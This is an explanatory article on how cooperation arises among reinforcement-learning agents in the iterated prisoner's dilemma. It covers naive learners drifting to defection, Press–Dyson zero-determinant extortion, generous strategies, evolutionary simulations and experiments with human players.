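# How cooperation emerges in multi-agent reinforcement learning: diverse co-players, extortion and sequence models

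## Why self-interested learning agents end up defecting

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training procedure adjusts it to collect more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a full game. Many training procedures are policy-gradient methods, in which the agent plays a batch of episodes and the procedure then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises expected reward. This makes actions with better-than-average results more probable.

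Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents into one environment, each with its own rewards. When those rewards partly conflict, agents that each maximise their own reward often all earn less than they could have by cooperating. Researchers have studied this failure most closely in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The game

Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) describe the usual form of the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying saves a suspect one year whatever the other does, so both testify, and each serves a year more than if both had stayed silent.

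Here, staying silent is cooperation and testifying is defection. Counting each year in prison as −1 and adding 2 to every outcome gives the payoff table used in *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). Each cell lists the agent's reward first.

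| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The same numbers describe what evolutionary theorists call the donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* sets the cost at 1 and leaves the benefit b open, and b = 2 gives this table. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) point out in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* that over many rounds, a player's payoff depends only on how often each side cooperates, not when. With these numbers, an agent's average reward per round is twice its co-player's cooperation rate, minus its own.

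In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) states the conditions as inequalities. Mutual cooperation must yield a higher reward than mutual defection (1 against 0), being exploited (1 against −1), and taking turns at exploiting each other (1 against an average of ½). There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed, where exploiting a cooperator yields a higher reward than cooperating with it, or fear, where mutual defection is better than being exploited, or both, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

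### Equilibria, and what repetition adds

An agent's best response is the strategy that earns it the most given the others' strategies. When every agent plays a best response to the rest, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and no agent gains by changing alone. In a single round, defecting is the best response to either move, since it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other agent cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium.

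In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously in each round and can base their moves on earlier ones. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 100. An agent that always defects earns 2 in the first round and nothing after that. An agent that defects every other round alternates between earning 2 and −1, for a total of 50. Cooperation is therefore the better response to tit-for-tat, and two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, each earning 1 per round.

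Cooperating is the best response to tit-for-tat only if future rewards matter enough. Learning algorithms usually weight later rewards by a discount factor γ, so a reward one round away counts γ times as much as one now. For this payoff table, γ must be at least ½. Cooperation can also fail if both players know which round is last. They can defect in that round without retaliation, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and by this reasoning cooperation unravels back to the start. Theorists avoid the problem by making the game endless or letting it stop at random. Weis and colleagues ran 100 rounds, which they judged long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

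Tit-for-tat is a memory-one strategy, which means its next move depends only on what both players did in the previous round. A memory-one strategy is described by five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table leaves out the opening move. The first letter of each outcome is the player's own action, C for cooperate and D for defect.

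| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Repeating the game adds cooperative equilibria, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Cooperating with a player that always defects loses 1 each time and doesn't change that player's behaviour, so two such players are still in equilibrium at 0 each. There are infinitely many other equilibria between full cooperation and constant defection, according to a family of results called folk theorems. Meulemans and colleagues describe the cooperative equilibria as "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that maximise their own reward.

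### From random play to mutual defection

A naive learner is an agent that improves its own reward while treating its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write its update as

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, V₁ is the first agent's expected discounted reward and δ is the size of the step. The co-player's θ₂ enters as a constant, although the co-player is about to take a step of its own.

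Two naive learners that start with random play each cooperate half the time, whatever happened before, and earn an average of ½ per round. Cooperating earns a learner 1 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 0, while defecting earns 2 or 0, an average of 1. Because the co-player doesn't react to the learner's choices, cooperating brings no later reward to make up for the lost point. The first update therefore makes both learners less likely to cooperate after every outcome. Each update is right given the co-player's current behavior, but together the updates lower both learners' earnings from ½ per round to roughly 0.

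As the two learners drift toward defection, they don't become reciprocal enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a co-player is more likely to cooperate after being given cooperation than after being given defection, and call the difference in probability r. Cooperating once lowers an agent's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff by 2r in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if r is above ½ (slightly more with discounting). Tit-for-tat has an r of 1, and a naive learner facing a fixed tit-for-tat player would easily learn to cooperate. Random play has an r of 0. As the two learners drift, r rises somewhat because they train most on the outcomes they meet most. Once both cooperate a quarter of the time, about nine rounds in sixteen are mutual defection and one in sixteen is mutual cooperation, so the probability of cooperating after mutual defection falls faster than the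 probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation. But r stays far below ½.

Simulations show the same outcome. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners with memory-one policies in 50 runs, with a discount factor of 0.96, and found an average reward of −1.98 per round. Their payoffs are prison years with a minus sign, so this is 0.02 on the scale used here, or almost complete mutual defection. The result was the same whether the learners had exact gradients or estimated them from sampled play. The discount factor was well above the minimum needed for mutual tit-for-tat to be an equilibrium of that game, so the learners defected even though a cooperative equilibrium existed.

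Whether learners end up defecting seems to depend a good deal on where they begin. LaPorte and colleagues followed the payoff gradient from 6,561 evenly spaced memory-one strategies. Their equation would also describe two identical naive learners that adjusted their cooperation probabilities directly and in tiny steps. Of the starting points, 1,835 led to full cooperation, 1,375 led to full defection, and the rest led elsewhere. These counts are for a benefit ten times the cost, which favors cooperation far more than a benefit of twice the cost. Even so, the gradient lowered all four cooperation probabilities at about half of the starting points.

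*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves an exception, in which self-interested agents learn to cooperate. It studies Q-learning, where an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent remembers one round and plays against a copy of itself. If play is uniformly random, always defecting is the only policy consistent with the estimates. But if the agent then starts from defection with estimates that are too optimistic, it can learn to cooperate. Its estimate for mutual defection falls as it receives lower rewards than estimated, until cooperating has the higher estimate. The two copies then alternate between cooperating together and defecting together, and finally settle on win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates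 whenever both players made the same move in the last round.

The proof assumes that both players share one set of estimates, so they change strategy together. It also requires a game that rewards cooperation more than the one above does. With the payoffs above, a player who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift earns 2 and then 0, while steady cooperation earns 1 and 1. The totals are equal, but defection's reward comes earlier, so any discounting favors defection. Bertrand and colleagues refute the general claim that naive learners must defect, but their result doesn't change the prediction for this payoff table and a random start.

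### The first deep-learning studies

Early work with deep neural networks, in 2017, gave similarly mixed results. Leibo and colleagues wanted dilemmas in which agents must learn a whole course of behaviour to cooperate, so they built two games on a grid. In Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove the other agent for a while. The shooter gets no reward for the hits but can then collect all the apples. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey, and a capture gives a higher reward when both are close by. The agents were independent Q-learners with neural networks, and each treated the other as part of its environment.

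After 40 million steps of training, agents in Gathering fired often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, agents hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was larger. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation was that extra capacity favoured whichever behaviour was harder to learn, since aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone. More capable learners are therefore not generally more cooperative. Weis and colleagues found the same nine years later in the plain iterated game, where networks that had access to the whole history of play still collapsed into mutual defection when they trained only against each other.

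### Two difficulties

Meulemans and colleagues attribute the problem to two features of games with partly conflicting rewards. The first is equilibrium selection. These games can have infinitely many Nash equilibria, some of them very bad, so reaching one doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A naive learner's update doesn't favour the equilibria that give all agents higher rewards.

The other is non-stationarity: the environment keeps changing because the other agents in it are learning too. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that an action that worked yesterday will work equally well tomorrow. With a learning co-player it may not, partly because the co-player learns from the agent's own actions, including its defections. A naive learner ignores this influence. Foerster and colleagues proposed taking it into account, and agents that consider how their behaviour changes what co-players learn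 are now called learning-aware agents.

Training all the agents centrally, with shared information, would avoid the non-stationarity. Meulemans and colleagues object that this usually requires too many resources, and is impossible when different parties develop their agents separately.

### Learning in the weights and learning in context

The more recent experiments use sequence models, neural networks that take a history as input and predict or choose what comes next. They include recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from step to step, and the transformers behind today's language models. Unlike a memory-one policy, which uses only the previous round, a sequence model in round 80 can base its move on all 79 earlier rounds, so it can change its behaviour in two ways.

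In-weight learning is the ordinary kind, in which training changes the network's weights across episodes. Suppose a network opens most of its games by defecting and a few by cooperating, against co-players that tend to respond in kind. It earns more reward in the games it opens by cooperating, so the next update shifts its weights to make cooperation more likely in the first round of later episodes, before it has seen its co-player act.

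In-context learning happens within one episode, without changing the network's weights. For example, a trained network might defect in the first round against an unknown co-player, which then defects in the second. The network tries cooperating, the co-player cooperates a round later, and the network cooperates from then on. If the co-player had cooperated regardless, the same network would have kept defecting. Weis and colleagues regard this as a fast counterpart of the naive learner, because the network moves towards the best response to its co-player within a few rounds instead of over many weight updates, and the co-player can influence which behaviour it settles on.

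They claim that training against diverse co-players produces this kind of adaptation, and that this adaptation leaves an agent open to extortion. Extortion here means playing so that the other agent's best response is to cooperate, while keeping the larger share of the gains. They also claim that two agents extorting each other are driven towards cooperation. The question is whether each step holds up, and whether the resulting cooperation survives outside the small two-player game of the original experiments.

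## Game theory: what extortion is and why yielding to it pays

Extortion usually means gaining an advantage by force or open threats. The iterated prisoner's dilemma allows an implicit form that uses only the choices to cooperate or defect, as Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) point out in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*. The idea comes from *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012), which showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can impose a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the co-player does. Some of these relations amount to extortion, and with them the player can earn several times as much as the co-player.

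Press and Dyson found this by accident, according to Press in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. Press was searching for stable strategies by computer, and his program kept crashing at strategies that all lay on one plane. The program relied on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects the player's own score, which was false on that plane. Dyson sent him the general result a day later.

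### The determinant argument

Player X cooperates with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ after the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, and player Y does so with probabilities q₁ to q₄. Each player's own action is listed first. These eight probabilities determine how likely each outcome is to follow any given outcome. Over many rounds, the four outcomes usually settle into steady frequencies, and a player's average payoff is the average of its four possible payoffs, weighted by these frequencies.

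Write the frequencies as a list v and the chances of moving between outcomes as a 4 × 4 table M. "Steady" means that another round leaves v unchanged, so vM = v. Standard algebra solves this equation with determinants. A determinant is a single number calculated from a square table. It stays the same when one column is added to another, and it is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. Press and Dyson subtracted 1 along the diagonal of M, added its first column to the second and third, and replaced the fourth with any list f of four numbers, one per outcome:

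| Outcome (X, Y) | Both cooperate next | X cooperates next | Y cooperates next | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

The determinant of this table is proportional to the long-run average of f. If f lists X's payoffs, dividing the determinant by its value for f = (1, 1, 1, 1) gives X's average payoff, s_X. Using Y's payoffs instead gives s_Y.

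The second column contains only X's probabilities. X can therefore choose them so that this column is a multiple of some combination of the payoffs, α times X's payoff plus β times Y's payoff plus a constant γ. With that same combination as f, two columns are proportional and the determinant is zero, whatever Y's probabilities are. The long-run average of the combination must then be zero too:

α·s_X + β·s_Y + γ = 0

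Press and Dyson call these zero-determinant strategies. X can't impose every such relation, because p₁ to p₄ must lie between 0 and 1. It can't fix its own payoff, for example, but it can fix Y's anywhere between the values for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. With the payoffs 1, −1, 2 and 0, cooperating with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 keeps Y's long-run average payoff at ½ whatever Y does, so a learner in Y's place would have nothing to learn.

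### The extortion factor and an example

An extortioner imposes the relation

s_X − P = χ · (s_Y − P)

where P is the payoff for mutual defection. The extortioner's surplus over mutual defection is then χ times the co-player's surplus, and Press and Dyson call χ (the Greek letter chi) the extortion factor. With P = 0, an extortioner with χ = 3 simply earns three times as much as its co-player.

To find such a strategy, take the extortioner's payoff minus three times the co-player's for each outcome, and multiply by a small positive number φ. The result is how far the extortioner's probability of cooperating should differ from its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. With φ = 0.1:

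| Last round (extortioner, co-player) | Own payoff − 3 × co-player's | Last move + adjustment | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C, D | −1 − 6 = −7 | 1 − 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D, C | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D, D | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The extortioner cooperates four times in five after mutual cooperation, and half the time after defecting against a co-player who cooperated. It never cooperates after mutual defection, so the co-player has to cooperate first.

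Let q be the co-player's long-run average rate of cooperation, however irregular its behaviour. A player's average payoff in this game is twice the co-player's cooperation rate minus the player's own rate, so the three-to-one relation holds only if the extortioner cooperates at the rate 5q/7, or five times for every seven times the co-player does. The extortioner then earns 9q/7 per round and the co-player earns 3q/7.

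### Why the co-player cannot escape

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) proves the relation without determinants, and *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2012) shortens the proof to a few lines. In the example, the extortioner's probability of cooperating changes each round by an expected one tenth of the payoff difference, which is the extortioner's payoff minus three times the co-player's. Over a whole game, the intermediate probabilities cancel, so these changes add up to the last probability minus the first, which is at most 1. The payoff differences therefore add up to at most 10 points in expectation, however long the game is, and their average per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

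The proof assumes nothing about the co-player, which may learn, change its strategy every round or remember the whole game. Press and Dyson had also shown that a longer memory doesn't help against a memory-one player. So a transformer that reads all the earlier rounds can't change the three-to-one relation any more than tit-for-tat can.

Ueda (2026) extends this bound to all zero-determinant strategies in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*. Over 100 rounds, the game length that Weis and colleagues used, the example can miss its target by at most 0.1 points per round. If the extortioner opens by defecting, any miss favours it. The bound also shows that a strategy with a larger φ controls the payoffs more tightly. The largest φ for χ = 3 is 1/7, which lowers the limit on the total miss from 10 points to 7. At that value, the extortioner cooperates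 with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperates and never after it defects.

### Why yielding pays

The co-player earns 3q/7, so it earns more the more it cooperates. Its best response is to always cooperate, which gets it 3/7 of a point per round. The extortioner then gets 9/7, more than the 1 point each would get from mutual cooperation.

A single concession to the extortioner earns the co-player more than it loses. Suppose both players are defecting, and the co-player cooperates once and then goes back to defecting. It loses 1 point by cooperating. The extortioner cooperates in the next round with probability 0.5, and each time it cooperates, it does so again in the following round with probability 0.3. It therefore cooperates an average of 5/7 times in response. Each time gives the co-player 2 points, for a total of 10/7 and a net gain of 3/7. The extortioner gains 2 points from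 the concession and loses 5/7 by responding, for a net gain of 9/7.

An extortioner returns less than all of the co-player's cooperation, but more than the half needed to make cooperating worthwhile. A higher extortion factor brings it closer to half. When the co-player always cooperates, the results are:

| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner's cooperation rate | Extortioner earns | Co-player earns |
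|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 71% | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 57% | 1.43 | 0.14 |
| No upper limit | towards 50% | towards 1.50 | towards 0 |

The extortioner soon gains little from demanding more. Raising χ from 3 to 10 adds 0.14 points to its payoff but cuts the co-player's by two thirds, which removes most of the co-player's reason to cooperate. Extortion also lowers the players' combined payoff, which at χ = 3 is 1.71 per round instead of the possible 2.

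Full cooperation is the best response, but a learner that adjusts its strategy in small steps might get stuck before reaching it. Press and Dyson tested this numerically with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 and an extortion factor of 5. They had the co-player increase its own reward in small steps in ten different ways, and every run ended at the maximum for both players, 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the co-player. They had no general proof, but Chen and Zinger (2014) showed in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that every path along which the co-player's reward keeps rising leads to the maximum, as long as the co-player doesn't stop early or slow to a halt. The proof requires the average of the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited to lie between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The example with payoffs of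 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation meets this condition, because its average is ½.

A naive learner therefore ends up cooperating with an extortioner even if it starts from complete defection. At that starting point, the only probability that affects its reward is the probability of cooperating after mutual defection, and raising it increases the reward. A learner that estimates its gradients from sampled play has to cooperate occasionally for its estimates to reflect this.

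A co-player that understands the situation can instead refuse to yield. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the co-player always defects, it loses 3/7 of a point per round and the extortioner loses three times as much, so refusal may persuade the extortioner to lower χ. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing only loses the co-player points. In experiments by Hilbe and colleagues, human players withheld some cooperation, even though this reduced their own payoffs.

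### Two extortioners earn nothing

When two extortioners with χ = 3 meet, each one's strategy requires its average payoff to be three times the other's. Then s_X = 3s_Y and s_Y = 3s_X, so s_X = 9s_X, and both averages must be 0. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this point in their comment on Press and Dyson, writing that when two players each demand double, "both get nothing".

Once both players defect in the same round, which eventually happens, neither ever cooperates again. After mutual cooperation, each defects with probability 0.2, so both defect with probability 0.04. After a round in which only one defected, one player defects with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.5, so both defect with probability 0.35. Even if they start with mutual cooperation, they reach permanent mutual defection after about six more rounds on average.

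Two extortioners therefore don't come to cooperate if neither changes its strategy. But if one starts to learn while the other stays fixed, the learner has the same incentive to yield as any other co-player. It gains by making its first concession, and would gain most by cooperating fully. Mutual extortion can lead to cooperation only through learning of this kind.

### Tit-for-tat and generous strategies

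Tit-for-tat is the zero-determinant strategy with χ = 1. It makes the two players' average payoffs equal but doesn't determine how high they are. Two tit-for-tat players that both open by defecting earn 0 each, instead of the 1 they would earn by cooperating. If only one opens by defecting, they take turns exploiting each other and average ½. Against an extortioner with χ = 3, tit-for-tat ends in mutual defection, because the payoffs can be both equal and in a ratio of three to one only if they are zero.

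Generous strategies measure payoffs from mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define them as zero-determinant strategies under which both players earn the mutual-cooperation payoff R or else the generous player earns less than the other. In the notation used for extortion, the relation is

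R − s_X = χ · (R − s_Y)

so with χ = 3 the generous player bears three times as much of any shortfall. (Stewart and Plotkin write χ the other way up, as ⅓.) With φ = 0.1 again, the generous counterpart of the example cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. It never breaks off mutual cooperation, and one time in five it tries to restart cooperation after mutual defection.

Against a co-player that cooperates at rate q, the generous player earns (9q − 2)/7 and the co-player earns (4 + 3q)/7. The co-player's payoff rises with q at the same rate as it does against the extortioner. Both strategies therefore give a learner the same incentive to cooperate, but the learner earns 4/7 more against the generous player at every q. Each cell below lists the average payoff of the strategy named at the top of the column, followed by its co-player's. The entry for two tit-for-tat players assumes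 that both start by cooperating.

| Co-player | Extortioner, χ = 3 | Tit-for-tat | Generous, χ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.29, 0.43 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperates half the time | 0.64, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.36, 0.79 |
| Always defects | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.29, 0.57 |
| A copy of itself | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The generous player never outscores its co-player, but two generous players are in equilibrium at full cooperation, since neither can earn more than 1 against the other. The extortioner never earns less than its co-player and scores worst against another extortioner. Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 computer tournament showed the same contrast, as Shulman (2012) reports in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. An extortioner with χ = 2 won more of its matches than any other strategy except always defecting, but came second to last in total points.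 A generous strategy with the same factor slightly outscored generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. Shulman concludes that extortion works well against one adapting co-player but poorly among many.

### Limits of the theory

The theory is about long games. If each round is followed by another with a fixed probability, an extortioner needs that probability to be high enough, according to *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2017). It must also open with defection, while a generous player must open with cooperation. For χ = 3 and the payoffs used here, the minimum probability is 5/7, or three and a half rounds on average. At that minimum, the extortioner plays tit-for-tat but opens with defection, and its whole advantage comes from the first round. Milder extortion needs longer games, with a minimum probability of 4/5 for χ = 2,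 because in a shorter game the opening defection alone would give the extortioner more than its intended share.

It is also a theory of two-player games. Zero-determinant strategies exist for larger games too, but *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* notes that one player among many has very limited control over the others. In evolutionary models of large populations, extortioners meet each other more often as they spread, which is one reason they don't take over.

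The most restrictive assumption is that the extortioner never changes its strategy. Full cooperation is the best response to extortion, but the two strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because once the co-player always cooperates, the extortioner could earn 2 per round instead of 9/7 by always defecting. Hilbe and colleagues point out that this temptation can make an extortioner's success short-lived. A naive learner in the extortioner's place would start defecting, and its co-player would then learn to stop cooperating. To keep extorting, an agent must either be unable to change or account for how its co-player will learn. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents trained against naive learners develop strategies similar to extortion on their own.

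## Evolutionary models and human experiments: what becomes of extortioners

A fixed extortioner does well against a single co-player that adapts. Biologists and economists have studied what happens when other strategies can replace the extortioner, or when the co-player is a person who resents being extorted. In most of their evolutionary models, extortion doesn't last, but it can help cooperation get started.

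### Extortioners as catalysts

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which strategies that earn more spread, because their users have more offspring or because others imitate them. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, Nowak and Sigmund (1992) simulated a population of 99 random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat. All were reactive, meaning that they cooperated with one probability after the co-player cooperated and another after it defected. Near-constant defectors spread first, displacing the more trusting strategies. Once the trusting strategies had almost disappeared, the defectors had only each other to exploit, and the tit-for-tat players overtook them by cooperating among themselves. Then a more generous strategy, which forgives about a third of defections, replaced tit-for-tat. The programmer htpusa has published code that reruns the simulation, *reactive-PD*.

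Hilbe and colleagues found in their 2012 work on evolution that extortioners can play the same role. In their model, a player compares its average payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy. The selection strength determines how much the payoffs affect this choice. At a strength of 0, the player copies with probability ½ regardless of payoffs. At 1, it has a 0.73 probability of copying a player who earns one point more, and at 100 it is almost certain to copy that player. Players also occasionally switch to a random strategy, which represents mutation.

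A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 3, so mutual cooperation earned each of them 2 points per round. When the only strategies were always defect and win-stay, lose-shift, the population mostly defected, whatever its size. Against a constant defector, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every other round and loses half a point per round on average, so it can't spread from a few players in a population of defectors. In a large population, it earns more than always defect only once more than half the players use it.

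Adding extortioners with χ = 2 changed the outcome. Extortioners and constant defectors earn 0 against each other and against their own kind, so extortioners can take over a population of defectors by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift then spreads because it earns a little from each extortioner and 2 from each of its own kind. Adding tit-for-tat instead of extortioners had the same effect.

Population size matters because extortioners rarely meet anyone worth extorting. Suppose a population of M players contains one player who earns w per round against each extortioner, and everyone else is an extortioner. That player earns w from each of M − 1 matches. Each extortioner earns χw from its match with that player and nothing from its matches with other extortioners. The lone player therefore earns more than each extortioner when M is greater than 1 + χ, which for χ = 3 means a population of at least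 five.

Extortioners can coexist with unconditional cooperators, whom they exploit. With the payoffs 1, −1, 2 and 0 and χ = 3, the population settles at two extortioners for every three cooperators. This mixture is unstable if other strategies can enter, because a constant defector earns more in it than either type.

Hilbe and colleagues then let mutants use any memory-one strategy and followed ten million of them at a selection strength of 100. Populations of more than about ten players spent less time near extortion than expected by chance. Larger populations moved towards win-stay, lose-shift and earned more.

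This success depends on the payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift is a strict equilibrium only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. When the benefit is exactly twice the cost, as in the game with payoffs 1, −1, 2 and 0, constant defectors earn more than win-stay, lose-shift in any mixture of the two. Extortioners could still help a population move away from defection in that game, but a strategy other than win-stay, lose-shift would then have to establish cooperation.

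### Winning matches and dying out

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, describe a strategy that wins every match and still goes extinct. They used the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 and a zero-determinant strategy that holds any co-player to 2 points per round. It beats win-stay, lose-shift by 2.45 points to 2. But it earns only 2 against copies of itself, while win-stay, lose-shift earns 3 against its own copies. In their equations, win-stay, lose-shift took over from every starting mixture they tried, and simulations with 1,024 players gave the same result.

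That strategy fixes the co-player's payoff, which isn't quite extortion. Adami and Hintze argue from the payoffs alone that extortioners do even worse, because they hold each other to the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Adami and Hintze also found that zero-determinant play is fragile under mutation. It can beat one particular generous cooperator when strategies are fixed, but a population seeded with it evolved into that cooperator over about 500 generations. Most mutants of a zero-determinant strategy lose its special property and do badly.

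The exception is a strategy that recognises its own kind, cooperates with it and uses zero-determinant play on everyone else. It beats constant defectors once it makes up more than a fifth of the population. But if the rival strategy also learns to recognise its own kind, the required share rises to 69%.

Generous strategies last much longer. Stewart and Plotkin started 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players at extortion, with a benefit of three times the cost and a selection strength of 1, and allowed only zero-determinant strategies. On average the populations evolved from extortion to generosity. The theory behind this calls a strategy robust if no mutant replaces it more often than a mutant with no advantage would, which happens with probability 1/N in a population of N. Under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust against every possible mutant if

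χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1)

where χ measures generosity as before. The limit is 1.97 for 100 players and approaches 2 in very large populations. It comes from the course of an invasion. Mutants start out rare and mostly meet residents, so the mutants' shortfall from mutual cooperation in those matches counts about twice as much as the residents'. A generous player with χ = 3 gives away too much to be safe.

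The condition doesn't depend on the benefit or the cost, so generous strategies can succeed where win-stay, lose-shift can't. When any memory-one strategy could arise, populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance, though the share expected by chance was very small because these strategies occupy only a tiny part of the strategy space. In very small populations, however, extortioners were common and generous players were almost absent.

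### Where the parallel with trained agents breaks down

In the evolutionary models, selection replaces strategies in a population, and a mutant can have any strategy. Gradient learning changes one agent's strategy in small steps, so an agent moving from extortion to cooperation has to pass through the strategies in between. The evolutionary models therefore can't show that gradient learning would follow the same path.

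The first step of the catalyst result is especially hard to carry over to trained agents, because extortioners spread among defectors by chance, and an agent that follows exact gradients doesn't drift like that. When both players always defect, only the agent's probability of cooperating after mutual defection affects its reward, and the gradient keeps that probability at zero. If trained agents learn to extort, something other than drift must cause it.

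Extortion does well in small evolutionary populations because beating a neighbour is nearly as good as earning more. An agent trained on its own reward gains nothing from beating its co-player, so a small evolutionary population is not equivalent to a small number of learning agents.

Two separately trained agents look more like two populations that play only against each other, so that an extortioner never meets another from its own population. Hilbe and colleagues also studied this case, simulating 80 hosts, each with 25 symbionts, all cooperating at the start. When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same pace, both ended up defecting, much as two naive learners do. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they gained at first by cooperating less, but the hosts then evolved extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus. Biologists call this advantage for the slower-evolving side the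 Red King effect. The nearest counterpart in machine learning would be a network whose weights change slowly, facing one that adapts within each episode. But the hosts are a whole population under selection, so the model doesn't show whether a single network would find extortion by gradient steps.

### People against programs

In their 2014 experiment, Hilbe and colleagues had 60 biology students play 60 rounds each against a computer program. They did not tell the students how long the game would last or what they were playing against. Mutual cooperation paid 30 cents, mutual defection 10, exploiting the other player 50 and being exploited nothing. Sixteen students played against a strong extortioner (χ = 3) and 14 played against a mild one (χ = 1.5). The other 30 played against generous programs of matching strengths.

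Full cooperation was the best response to all four programs. Students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs but in only 34.2% with the extortioners. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, their cooperation rose from 53% to 76% with the generous programs and from 30% to 40% with the extortioners, though the second rise could be due to chance. By the end, a third of those facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all. The extortioners outscored the students, as the theory requires, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners.

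A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less against the strong extortioner lost about 1.1 cents per round, and the program lost 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the reduced cooperation as punishment, and more than half the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

Fairness may be only part of the explanation. Students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. Someone who simply reciprocates will cooperate less with an extortioner because it defects more, even if they never notice that the shares are unequal. An extortioner is also never the first to cooperate after mutual defection, so a cautious student might not discover that cooperating would earn them more.

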